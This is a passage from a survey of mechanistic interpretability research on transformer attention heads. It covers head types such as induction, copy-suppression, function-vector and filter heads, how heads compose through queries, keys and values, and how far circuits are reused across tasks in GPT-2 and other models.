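The result also showed that two older labels, each from a narrow task, referred to one mechanism. Some heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lower the logit of the correct name because other heads have already predicted it and it appears earlier in the sentence. "Anti-induction" heads, described by other researchers, lower the logit of a token that would continue a repeated sequence. L10H7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on tests of both behaviors.

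McDougall and colleagues don't explain what determines how strongly the head acts in a given context. In GPT-2 medium, the matching test picked out two of the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct name, and the Pythia models show a weaker version of this result. The researchers did not work out the mechanism in the same detail in either case.

### Function-vector, retrieval and filter heads

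Todd and colleagues gave models prompts made of worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and patched in one head's recorded output at a time. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, averaged over tasks. From GPT-J's 448 heads, they took the ten with the highest scores and added up their average outputs for a given task to get that task's function vector.

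Adding that vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions that the models got right when they had ten examples. They are good evidence that the group of heads carries the task, but they don't determine how many function-vector heads a model has. Todd and colleagues chose the group's size, keeping 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in the largest Llama 2, scaling roughly with the number of heads in the model.

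Researchers find retrieval heads by hiding a sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asking the model about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that a head gets credit each time the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model produces next. When developers train a base model further, on longer texts or for chat, the resulting model uses the same retrieval heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads cut performance by up to half on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. Masking shows that the heads matter, but the score measures only where a head attends while the model copies, so any copying head could earn credit, including an induction head.

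When Llama-70B is given a list of objects and asked for the fruit, filter heads in its middle layers put most of their weight on the fruit. Sen Sharma and colleagues took the queries of 79 such heads and patched them into a prompt with a different list and a question about vehicles. In 86.3% of cases, the model then favored the fruit in the new list, so the queries carry the test ("is it a fruit?"). When the researchers also swapped the keys of two items, the model picked the wrong one of the two 78.3% of the time, so the keys carry what each item is. Function-vector heads scored 0.2% in the main experiment and ordinary induction heads scored zero, which supports giving filter heads their own entry.

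Ablating the 79 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on questions the model normally got right, while ablating 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. The heads handle only some kinds of filtering. They could pick out people by profession (83.6%) but not words that rhyme (4.1%). On a counting task, accuracy was still 89.8% after the researchers ablated the heads they had found for that task. If the question comes before the list, patching the queries has almost no effect, because the model then mostly checks each item as it appears and marks those that match. This filter would therefore need two entries in a catalogue organized by wiring, but only one if the catalogue were organized by function.

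### Lookups in MLP layers

Researchers have named fewer circuit parts made of neurons. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. They traced the circuit for this task and found that the last MLP layers raise the logits of years later than the start year. Related tasks activated the same circuit.

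The first MLP layer in Pythia-1.4B contains a simpler lookup. Gould and colleagues ablated its neurons one at a time and selected the 16 that mattered most for counting upward. The activity of these neurons rose and fell as the input number increased, most often with a period of ten. A separate probe, trained to read the last digit from the layer's output, found directions similar to those the autoencoder found, so the digit features are unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

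Addition needs a lookup with two inputs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for each attention layer, made of thousands of heads that can each write along only one direction. For the prompt "36+62=", the substitute for Llama-3.1-8B used three of these heads to bring the first number to the last position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another three heads did the same for 62.

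These units copy the numbers but don't add them. With its attention weights fixed, a head only sums what it copies, and a sum of separate signals can't detect that two conditions hold together. A neuron can detect this. Let x be 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the second ends in 2 and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both conditions hold, and the neuron's output weights can raise the score of every answer that ends in 8. A set of such neurons would act as an addition table for last digits, and other neurons could estimate the size of the answer.

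### How many jobs does a head have?

Gould and colleagues also studied their successor head on ordinary text. They took random passages and found where ablating the head made the model's next-token prediction worse. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. The rest included completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens and predicting a later item in a sequence that was not the next one, while 28.7% fitted none of these categories.

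Having several roles seems to be normal for attention heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. For example, one head in layer 10 both repeats numbers and completes web addresses. The survey considered only the ten features most closely tied to each head, so heads that appeared to have one role may have others.

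*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) automated the search with a method called MAPS, which uses a head's writing half to score every pair of input and output tokens. It then checks pairs that share a relation, such as France and Paris. A head counts as a country-to-capital head if the right capital is among its top outputs for at least 15% of countries. Removing the heads that MAPS selected for this relation cut Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. MAPS also found further functions for every head that earlier papers had named.

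Elhelo and Geva labelled attention heads in six models using 20 relations, which they sorted into four broad categories. The share of labelled heads with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 xl, 20% in the Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. These figures are much lower than 90% mainly because the test is coarser, since it doesn't count heads whose relations all fall within one category. The decline in larger models is harder to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that larger models give each head more functions. Elhelo and Geva's count doesn't rule this out, because a large model's heads may do many things outside the 20 relations.

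In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied attention heads in a commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had described one head as measuring the width of a line of text, but on ordinary text it also linked the two halves of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Another head had been named for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to find whatever earlier content the model was about to repeat. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single job, though they had no description precise enough to test.

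*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) similarly reports a few "general-purpose" heads that helped with several grammatical relations and language pairs.

If a head has several jobs, ablating it shows that the head matters but not which job it matters for. A table should then probably list jobs and record which heads do them. He and colleagues tried to separate the jobs with their narrow units. In Pythia-160M, they recovered successor, copy-suppression and induction behaviour without training the units to find them, and about 25% of all units were spread over more than one original head. Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that exists only across heads. This is compatible with He and colleagues' result, since their example of a spread-out unit, which repeats the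 word "you", is split between two heads that both do induction anyway.

Each narrow unit can write in only one direction, so induction is split across separate units for "you", last names, abbreviations and so on. Luger and colleagues argue that succession and copying may be better understood as single behaviours. These units may be too fine for a catalogue, while heads are too coarse. Similarly, the number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 depends on the tool used.

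### Behaviour or mechanism?

Some labels rest only on where a head attends. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads that react when a token has already occurred. Four heads in GPT-2 small attended to the earlier copy at least 51 times as much as to a random earlier token, far more than any other head did. Balogh then fixed the length of the text and inserted words that had not occurred before. One of the four, L3H0, attended strongly to the earlier text whether or not the inserted word had occurred before, as ordinary heads did. An earlier version of the work had fitted a neat curve to this head's errors, but the curve had tracked the length of the text.

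Balogh kept the other three as a separate type because they respond to any repeated word, while the known duplicate-token heads respond mainly to names. The case for L1H11 is weak, though, because it wrongly flagged 62.7% of new words as repeats when the text had five distinct tokens, and all of them when it had 50. The other two, L0H1 and L0H5, wrongly flagged at most 4% even with 180 distinct tokens.

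Ablation and readable information can also mislead about what a head does. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) labels heads ambitiously, using a classifier to match them with human cognitive functions involved in reasoning, and concludes that the heads have intrinsic roles that recur across model families. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested how much evidence is needed to assign a head a role. In one model, ablating a few heads damaged arithmetic with clock times, information about the task could be read from the heads' activity, and restoring one head's normal output repaired 82% of the damage. These results meet the usual standards for saying that the head does time arithmetic.

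Quirke then patched the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch that didn't change the operation raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context. None of the heads Quirke tested in three models passed every test, although only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task had the full set of controls. The same method detected function vectors, which suggests that it can find a computation that transfers between prompts, at least when the prompt doesn't specify the task. Filter heads pass a similar test, so their label is more informative about mechanism than "time arithmetic" would be.

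Even a label that passes such a test may describe little of what a head does. The scores for function-vector and filter heads come from prompts that researchers wrote for the purpose. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city that didn't belong. In 98% of them, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. But on ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places.

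## How does one attention head build on another?

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. It can't find that token by itself, because a token's own vector has no information about what came before it. A head in an earlier layer first has to add that information to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out the algebra of such connections in small transformers with at most two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Its formulas ignore layer normalization, a rescaling step that real models apply whenever a component reads from the stream.

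### Where to look and what to copy

Let x_d be the residual stream's vector at the current token and x_s its vector at a token the head could attend to. The QK matrix gives each such pair a score:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ · W_QK · x_s

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds this to the stream at the current token:

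output(d) = sum over s of weight(d, s) · W_OV · x_s

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V are each the product of two narrower matrices. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. W_OV is therefore a 768 by 768 matrix, but everything the head copies passes through only 64 dimensions. A head reads from and writes to a small part of the stream, and two heads can easily use parts that don't overlap.

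What a head copies from a token doesn't depend on which later token attends to it. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors caused by this in the weights of one-layer models. For example, if a head copies from "keep" to raise the logit of "mind" after "keep ... in" and of "bay" after "keep ... at", it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep ... in" and of "mind" after "keep ... at".

### Three ways to connect

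An earlier head's output can enter a later head through its query, its key or its value. Call the earlier head h1 and the later one h2. If h1 has read a vector y, it has written W_OV(h1) · y into the stream. Putting that into the formulas for h2 gives a different matrix product in each case:

| Kind | Where h1's output enters h2 | Matrix product | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The query, at the current token | W_QK(h2)ᵀ · W_OV(h1) | What h2 matches against earlier tokens |
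| K-composition | The key, at a token h2 could attend to | W_QK(h2) · W_OV(h1) | How well that token matches |
| V-composition | The value, at the token h2 attends to | W_OV(h2) · W_OV(h1) | What h2 copies |

If h2 doesn't read any direction that h1 writes, the product is zero and the two heads can't communicate directly. Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of a connection with a composition score:

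composition score = ‖M · W_OV(h1)‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖W_OV(h1)‖)

Here M is W_QK(h2)ᵀ, W_QK(h2) or W_OV(h2), depending on the kind of composition, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the simplest case, one head writes along a single direction and the other reads along a single direction. The score is then the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if the directions match, 0.71 at 45 degrees and 0 at a right angle. Real heads read and write along many directions, and random matrices overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

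In V-composition, h2 copies what h1 has already copied, so the pair acts like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is W_OV(h2) · W_OV(h1). For example, two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that copies from two tokens back. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Virtual heads could therefore handle many jobs too small to justify a head of their own.

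In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, virtual heads contributed little. The researchers measured this by saving the model's attention patterns, then rerunning the model with those patterns fixed and the paths through two heads removed. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

### The induction head, token by token

In the text A B C D E A, an induction head should predict B next, because B followed the earlier A. Suppose the residual stream has one set of directions for the current token ("this token is A", "this token is B") and a separate set for the previous token ("the previous token was A", "the previous token was B").

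In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV matrix reads the identity of that earlier token and writes it along directions that encode the previous token. When B follows A, the representation at B now records that the previous token was A.

In the second layer, the induction head's QK matrix compares "this token is ..." at the current position with "the token before me was ..." at every position. Say that a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0. At the final A the head gets these values:

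| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | E | A |
| Mark left by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | D | E |
| Score from the final A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.7% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Weight without the previous-token head | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The OV matrix copies the identity of the attended token to the logits. If full attention to a token adds 10 to its logit, B gains 9.7 and no other token gains more than 0.13. The circuit uses K-composition because the previous-token head's output changes the key at B.

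Without the previous-token head, there are no marks and every score is zero, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly. It then favours A, which gains 3.3 because it occurs twice, while every other token gains 1.7. The previous-token head alone does no better, since at the final A it can only bring forward E.

More heads in the first layer would not solve the problem. Compare A B C D E A, where the right answer is B, with C B A D E A, where it is D. The two texts differ only at positions 1 and 3. In a one-layer model, the attention score for B depends only on B, the final A and their positions, so it is the same in both texts, and so is the score for D. The ratio of attention on B to attention on D is therefore also the same, and a head that copies what it attends to must get at least one of the texts wrong.

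*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves a general version of this limit, showing that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do the task. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a single layer must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough, even without MLP layers. Its construction is much like the one above, in that the first layer writes the previous token next to the current one and the second searches for a match.

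Trained models seem to work this way too. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually go together couldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers tested another two-layer model, which had learned a synthetic task with 99.99% accuracy. They blocked the first layer's direct route to the output but let the second layer use what the first layer had written. Accuracy fell only to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first layer's heads affected accuracy almost entirely through the heads that built on them.

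Induction heads in a trained model can rely on more than one earlier head. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of composition in their two-layer model showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. They later found a bug in their code, and the corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### What composition scores miss

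A composition score is computed from the weights alone, so it measures whether two heads could communicate, not whether they do on actual text. It also treats each head as a single unit, which makes it less reliable in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the scores on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small for sentences with two names. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

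Merullo and colleagues got a much clearer signal by splitting the matrices with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read along one direction and write along one direction. A head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small splits into 64 such pieces. They computed composition scores for each piece separately.

Merullo and colleagues studied a connection that helps the model avoid outputting a repeated name. A "mover" head, L9H9, copies a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads change its query so that it attends less to the repeated name. One piece of the inhibition head L8H6 had a composition score with L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Deleting the best-connected piece of a single inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. Keeping only the best-connected piece in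 each inhibition head reduced the preference from about 0.7 to 0.3, on a scale where 1 means full attention to the right name. Keeping only the piece that wrote most strongly reduced it to 0.04. The signal therefore travels along a direction that is not the head's strongest, which helps explain why a score for the whole head is so noisy.

This channel carries the position of the name to avoid, first or second, not the name itself. By replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of that one direction, the researchers could switch which name the mover head attended to. They also found a two-dimensional channel for V-composition, from a duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads. But they found no such narrow channel between a previous-token head and an induction head, the textbook example of K-composition. That connection may need more dimensions because the previous-token head's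 mark has to identify any of some 50,000 tokens, whereas a choice between two names needs only one dimension.

A narrow channel between heads can also run out of capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list reordered with one missing, and the model had to name the missing object. They varied the inhibition heads' output along three directions and mapped which object the mover head attended to. Each list position had its own region of this space, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and broke up. Placing the output in a suitable region for each answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three and to about 51% on lists of eight, which is roughly the unaltered model's accuracy on lists of four.

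Superposition is another problem. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in earlier layers already outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, so their outputs have to share directions. Suppose a head reads a mark of strength 1 while ten other features are active, each with strength 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with the mark's direction. If all ten contributions have the same sign, they add 1.0 to the reading, as much as the mark itself. If the signs are random, the typical error is about 0.3. A score computed from two heads' weights can't include this interference, because it depends on which features the text activates.

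### Newer ways to read connections

Recent methods mostly try to fix the score by comparing directions more carefully or by adding information from real text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the 64-dimensional space that one head can write to with the 64-dimensional space that another can read from, ignoring how strongly a head uses each direction. It pairs up the closest directions in the two spaces, and the projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between these pairs. The kernel is 0 when the spaces are at right angles and 64 when they are identical. For two random spaces of this size in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, it would be about 64² / 768 = 5.3.

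In a two-layer model, the kernel was high for only two connections, those from the two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score picked out only one of these and was also fairly high for many other pairs. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads have a known role. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and checked how many of the top pairs contained these heads. The kernel scored 0.395 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The composition score reached 0.265, barely above the roughly 0.25 expected from a random ranking.

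A method can score well on this test by finding the important heads, even if it connects them wrongly. The kernel also missed some published links, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads, and it did worse on V-composition than three of the four other measures that Yamagiwa and colleagues tested. The method assumes that every head has its own key and value matrices, but many recent models share these between heads.

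Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate Q- and K-composition scores for such models, because no single QK matrix describes a head at every distance between tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a separate interaction strength for each distance.

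*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) addresses another omission by including in its composition score an estimate of how the layers between two heads transform the earlier head's output. The researchers use patching to check that the connection matters. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies the decomposition to individual prompts. It treats each direction in a head's QK matrix as a candidate signal and traces which earlier components produced it.

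These methods assume that the directions from a singular value decomposition correspond to features the network uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they provably do, and reports evidence of the match in GPT-2 and Pythia. Singular directions are always at right angles to one another, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly at right angles too. The methods should therefore work worst where superposition is strongest. Narrow channels do appear in large models, however. In Llama-70B, Sen Sharma and colleagues patched only selected singular directions of the filter heads' QK matrices, and this changed the model's choice as predicted 76.6% of the time.

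Bushnaq and colleagues question whether the head is the right unit. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They train these pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output much. One head in the second layer, L1H1, looked like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But one query piece and one key piece produced this behaviour across most heads in the layer. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it.

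The same query piece also interacts with another key piece, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and a few common words. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Composition therefore also happens within a layer, where a query piece's effect depends on the key piece it is paired with. If larger models are similar, a score between two heads would measure only part of a connection between layers.

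### AND, OR and additive gates

Composition scores describe pairs, but most components receive input from several others, and the effect of one input can depend on the rest. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify these combinations as AND, OR and additive gates. They built a toy model of each, in which two heads feed a simple function. In the table, x is the sum of the two heads' outputs. Each head outputs 1, except that the second head in the additive gate outputs 1.5:

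| Gate | Function | Both heads on | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

A search that starts with the intact network and removes one head at a time finds both heads in the AND gate, because removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0. In the OR gate, removing either head alone doesn't change the output, so both look useless. The parallel circuits C1 and C2, described earlier as a problem for completeness, form an OR gate.

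Automated methods fail on OR gates in different ways. ACDC deletes the first head it tests and leaves it out because the deletion doesn't change the output. With the first head gone, the second matters, so ACDC keeps it. The search order determines which head survives. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection while all the others are in place, so it misses both heads.

The opposite search starts from a run on a different prompt and restores the original output of one component at a time. Restoring either head in an OR gate changes the output from 0 to 1, so this search finds both heads. It misses AND gates, because restoring one head leaves the output at 0. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify a connection as AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and additive if both do. The comparison is fair only when the two searches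 return circuits of similar size. If one returns many more connections, it will include additive ones that the other left out, and the method will misclassify them.

The method gave sensible results on Wang and colleagues' task in GPT-2 small. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one inhibition head. Additive gates often combined early and late components and contributed most to the output.

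The proportions are less informative because they depend on the search as well as the model. ACDC found about as many AND connections as OR and additive ones, while a method that learns a mask found mostly additive ones. Running both searches also made the results more repeatable. For circuits of 5,000 connections found with the learned mask, two runs with different random seeds differed in about 510 fewer connections than with removal alone. However, the circuits were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is mostly theoretical so far.

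### A longer chain

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced a circuit that uses all three kinds of composition. They trained a small transformer to apply a rule it had just seen to new inputs. Its encoder processes the prompt, and its decoder generates the answer and can attend to the encoder's tokens. Each has two layers of eight heads, along with MLP layers.

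One prompt asks for "B S A" and supplies three definitions: A = red, B = blue, and A S B = blue red. In the last definition, S is a function that outputs the colour of its second argument and then the colour of its first, so the answer is "red blue". After training on 10,000 such prompts, the model got 98% of 2,000 new ones right, although their combinations of colours and functions had not occurred in training.

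The circuit works by matching positions:

1. A question-broadcast head attends from each symbol in the definitions to its copy in the question. A picks up "third in the question", and B picks up "first".
2. A primitive-pairing head attends from each colour to its symbol and copies this position. Red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
3. Two retrieval heads work on the function's definition, A S B = blue red. One attends from each output colour to its symbol on the left, and the other attends to S. Together they seem to give the colour's place on the left-hand side, so blue carries "third" and red carries "first".
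4. As the decoder starts its answer, a scanner head attends to the first colour in the function's output, which is blue, and picks up "third".
5. The output head matches this "third" with the "third" that red carries from step 2, and copies red. For the next word, the scanner head moves on to the second colour and picks up "first", which leads the output head to blue.

V-composition links steps 1 and 2, because the pairing head copies what the broadcast head wrote. Together the two heads form a virtual attention head from the colours to the question. This virtual head is essential to the proposed algorithm, unlike those in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model. The output head uses the result of step 2 in its key and the result of step 4 in its query.

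Tang and colleagues tested the chain by ablating heads, which means replacing each head's output with its average. Ablating the question-broadcast head along with a similar head removed the information about position from the pairing head's output. Ablating the pairing head along with a similar one removed it from the output head's keys. On the query side, keeping only the two retrieval heads in the encoder preserved the position, and ablating either one disrupted it, as in an AND gate. They had first tried keeping one head at a time, which worked for the key side but not for the query side, where several heads each supply part of the information.

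One head both retrieves symbols in the function's definition and acts as the backup for the pairing head, so even in a network this small, the circuit's jobs don't map one-to-one onto heads.

Most of these ablations measured whether a position was still readable inside the network, not how many answers became wrong. Tang and colleagues got more direct evidence about the mechanism by swapping the position information of A and B in the question-broadcast head's values while keeping the output head's queries fixed. The output head's attention moved from red to blue, as the proposed algorithm predicts. They did not show that the model's answers also changed completely, which they attribute to other heads with similar roles. A full test would have to edit all of those heads together.

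## Do language models reuse the same parts in different tasks?

The circuit that Tang and colleagues traced does one job in one small network. A catalogue of parts would save far more work if the same heads appeared in many of a language model's circuits, because a researcher who understood a head in one task would already understand part of the circuit for another. Most research on this question starts from the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small.

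### From a repeated name to the right one

The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to", the model should predict "Matthew". Wang and colleagues proposed that the network finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
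|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | The second "Robert" | The first "Robert" | The position of the first "Robert" |
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | "had" | The first "Robert" | A mark that the previous token was "Robert" |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | The second "Robert" | "had" | The position of the first "Robert", and a signal that the name is a repeat |
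| Inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | The final "to" | The second "Robert" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "Robert" |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | The final "to" | "Matthew" | A higher logit for "Matthew" |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | The final "to" | Names | A lower logit for the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads | The final "to" | Mostly names | A higher logit for a name, mainly when the name movers are off |

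At the second "Robert", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Robert", and the induction heads attend to the word after it, which the previous-token heads have marked. Either way, the residual stream at the second "Robert" records where the first one was. The inhibition heads copy this record to the final "to" (V-composition), where it changes the queries of the name movers (Q-composition). The name movers then attend mostly to "Matthew" and copy it to the output.

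Wang and colleagues tested these links separately. When they fed a name through a name mover's OV matrix, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched in the duplicate-token and induction heads' output from sentences where the repeated name was in a different place. This reduced the right name's lead at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of the effect of patching the inhibition heads. The early heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name was, which fits the one-dimensional position channel into L9H9.

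The induction heads are wired as usual, but the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position rather than as a prediction of the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this output encodes the position.

Other parts of the account are also incomplete. Ablating all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5% because the backup heads took over, and the researchers found those heads only by repeating the search after the ablation. They did not check the weights of the duplicate-token heads, and one of these, L3H0, later failed Balogh's control for detecting repeats. The circuit also omits the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first does little harm, but the model can't do the task when all the MLP layers are ablated.

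### From names to colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the components of GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. The main difference was a negative name mover head, L19H1, which attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. This helps the model give the right answer, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small work against it. L19H1 affected the logit difference between the correct and repeated names more than any other head.

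They then tested GPT-2 medium on a task called Colored Objects. The prompt contains one solved example followed by a question such as "If there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, what colour is the pencil?" The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The early and late stages of the circuit resemble those of the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question has occurred before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The two strongest movers, L15H14 and L16H15, are also important movers in IOI. Between these stages, three "content-gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads. From the end of the prompt, they attend mainly to the object's name and the word "color" in the question, and steer the movers towards the right colour.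 When Merullo and colleagues blocked the gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

For both tasks, the researchers kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the search. The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Only the IOI circuit included the three inhibition heads and L19H1, and only the Colored Objects circuit included the three content gatherers.

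The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, so their signal did not help. L19H1 attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

The rise in accuracy alone is weak evidence of reuse, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should look. L19H1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help, and adjusting it alone gave 78.1% accuracy. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, which is better evidence because those heads work mainly by changing what later heads attend to, and the movers responded as they do in IOI. The movers' attention to the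 wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore works even in a prompt with no indirect object. Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 medium doesn't use this connection without intervention because the gatherers finish collecting information about the question too late for the inhibition heads, which are in about the same layers.

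### What does an overlap of 78% mean?

Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads out of 384 would share about two heads, so an overlap of 25 is far more than chance. But the exact overlap depends on the cut-off. Merullo and colleagues used 2% because it was the smallest cut-off that included the heads they had identified for both tasks, and they acknowledge that the field has no settled rule for what belongs in a circuit.

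They also chose Colored Objects because its solution looked like the one in IOI, in that both pick one item from a list and copy it. Comparing two tasks chosen for their similarity can show that reuse happens, but not how often.

For comparison, they traced the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years. An earlier comparison in GPT-2 small had found essentially no overlap between the greater-than circuit and the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 medium, the greater-than circuit had nine attention heads and nine MLP layers. Four of the heads were also in the Colored Objects circuit, and three were in the IOI circuit. Three of the four heads shared with Colored Objects were induction heads that attend to the start year. These counts understate the overlap, because the searches for the other two circuits covered only attention heads, so the MLP layers could not have matched.

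The model used nine MLP layers and seven attention heads to complete "The capital of France is". Four of these heads were mover heads that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits also use. All four are in the last third of the network and write directly to the output. Any task that ends in a single word needs something to write that word, so two circuits can have the same final heads even if the rest of their computation differs.

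The overlap also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 large, five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output were the same for IOI and Colored Objects. In GPT-2 XL, none were. But four of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as movers in both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover in both. Comparing the heads' roles would therefore show reuse that comparing the two top-ten lists would miss.

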